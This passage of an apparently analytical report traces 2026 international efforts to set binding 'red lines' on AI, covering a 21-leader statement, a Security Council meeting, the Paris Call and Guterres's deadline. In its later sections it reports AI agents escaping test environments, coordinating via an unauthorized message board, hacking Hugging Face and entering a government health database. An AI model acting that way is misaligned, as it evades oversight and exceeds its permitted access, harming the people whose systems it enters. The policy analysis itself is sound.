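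The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Australia and Spain. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). France's absence was odd because it was about to raise the same subject at the Security Council, and Le Monde Informatique mentioned the absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's G20 presidency in 2027, so even a government that wanted an agreement was not working to the organizers' deadline.

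On 23 September France's foreign minister chaired the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI was a matter of international security because it was making dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. The United States and China took opposite positions, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had dismissed existential risk as a distraction. He was now discussing how far dialogue should go, but the United States still opposed an international body with authority over AI.

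AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in New York that week. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. This shows how much attention governments were paying, though a speech is even less binding than the New Delhi declaration.

Six days after the Council met, Trump hosted the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, where they signed an accord on how they would develop AI. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", which means it isn't legally binding. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with European law. The accord is not an agreement between states, and it leaves the companies to police themselves, whereas the Global Call asked for robust enforcement.

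### Paris and a new deadline

France made its own attempt on 9 November. Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and six countries and ten companies signed a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing.

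The declaration's promise to build shutdown mechanisms is close to the organizers' termination principle, and companies made it alongside governments. But Stanciuc points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports CeSIA's verdict that it lacks teeth. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The six countries that signed were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. At least four of them had already signed the September statement, so the coalition had gained France but lost most of its other members. Britain again looked ahead to its G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

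On 24 November 2026 Guterres, the UN's most senior supporter of AI regulation, asked states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, by late 2027, as reported in Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). His term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. His request did not withdraw the end-of-2026 deadline, which the organizers had set, but he evidently didn't expect an enforceable agreement in the five weeks that remained.

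Guterres had also called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and he repeated that call at the Council in 2025. The talks that ended in November 2026 produced no treaty and led only to further talks.

### Measured against the two bars

The appeal's demand has not been met, because no new international agreement puts red lines on AI into operation and no international body can enforce them. The organizers cite the Council of Europe's convention on AI as a precedent. It is binding on the countries that join it, but it dates from 2024, and the organizers acknowledge that it doesn't regulate the technology itself.

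The September statement resembles the FAQ's less demanding second option in several ways. It was a joint text from an alliance of willing states, and its signatories were mostly heads of government, who outrank ministers. But it lacks the most important part, because the leaders asked UN members to consider an institution and did not launch negotiations on a treaty or say what a treaty should prohibit. A generous judge might call it a first draft of the statement the organizers wanted, but they did not get the statement itself.

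No General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations on red lines appears to have been proposed or adopted by early December, and no later ministerial statement seems to have launched such negotiations. A government could still circulate a draft resolution before the end of the year, but that would satisfy the word "initiated" and little else. CeSIA's complaint about the Paris Call suggests that the organizers would not count such a draft as success. They do not seem to have said publicly whether they regard the deadline as missed.

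The lower bar was probably still achievable. Twenty-one leaders were willing to sign a text that the United States opposed in spirit, and they could have added a sentence opening talks on one narrow prohibition, such as self-copying, without its permission. Canada did something similar with landmines. Perhaps some of the leaders feared trouble with the Trump administration, or thought a treaty would be pointless without the countries that build the most powerful models. Those are reasons for not wanting an agreement in 2026, and a different government might have weighed them differently. The higher bar was harder to meet because it required definitions, inspectors and the consent of at least one superpower, none of which existed at the start.

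### The campaign or the incidents?

Governments moved further in the autumn of 2026 than they had in the spring, and the organizers seek some of the credit. They report on their website that they have dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report recognizes red lines as an emerging idea in governance. UNESCO's network of civil society groups has a subgroup on red lines. CeSIA also noted that 145 professors in Germany had echoed the appeal by demanding binding rules and an international agreement with red lines.

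The timing suggests that the difference between February and September was mainly due to that summer's accidents. In February the campaign was five months old, already had all its famous supporters, and was running a workshop in New Delhi alongside the summit, where governments adopted a text that repeatedly used the word "voluntary". By September the campaign hadn't changed much, but OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Comparing two months is not conclusive, since the models had also become more capable, but it is hard to explain the difference by the campaign.

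The politicians said much the same. The leaders of the 21 countries justified their statement by citing AI systems that had escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained access to real-world systems. Türk took his examples of excessive power from known behavior. The organizers had hoped the UN's scientific panel would publish a brief on verifiable red lines, but it published one on AI agents that described the Hugging Face attack. By CeSIA's own account, AI's hacking ability brought Trump and Xi back to the subject in May, before any of this happened.

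The incidents also explain the governments' requests better than the campaign does. The governments asked for testing, outside access and the sharing of incident reports, which officials usually want after an accident. If the campaign had been the main influence, the September statement would probably have contained at least one prohibition, or the phrase "red lines" would have been more prominent in what followed. The Paris Call lists the efforts its signatories are building on, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the September statement and the Council's meeting, but it does not list the Global Call.

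The campaign is more likely to have had an effect in France than anywhere else. CeSIA is based in Paris and held a conference there under the label of France's G7 presidency, and France raised loss of control at the Security Council. No public document connects the campaign to France's action at the Council, and French diplomats could have learned of the issue from the news. Türk's use of the phrase "red lines" may also reflect the campaign's influence, although scientists were using the phrase before the campaign began.

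Segerie thought that an accident would change nothing unless somebody turned it into regulation, and the campaign had prepared to do so. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had published a model treaty on advanced AI, written with more than 25 specialists. CeSIA contributed the red lines, which would forbid autonomous cyberweapons, the circumvention of human control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The leaders left these prohibitions out of their September statement, although they had already been drafted.
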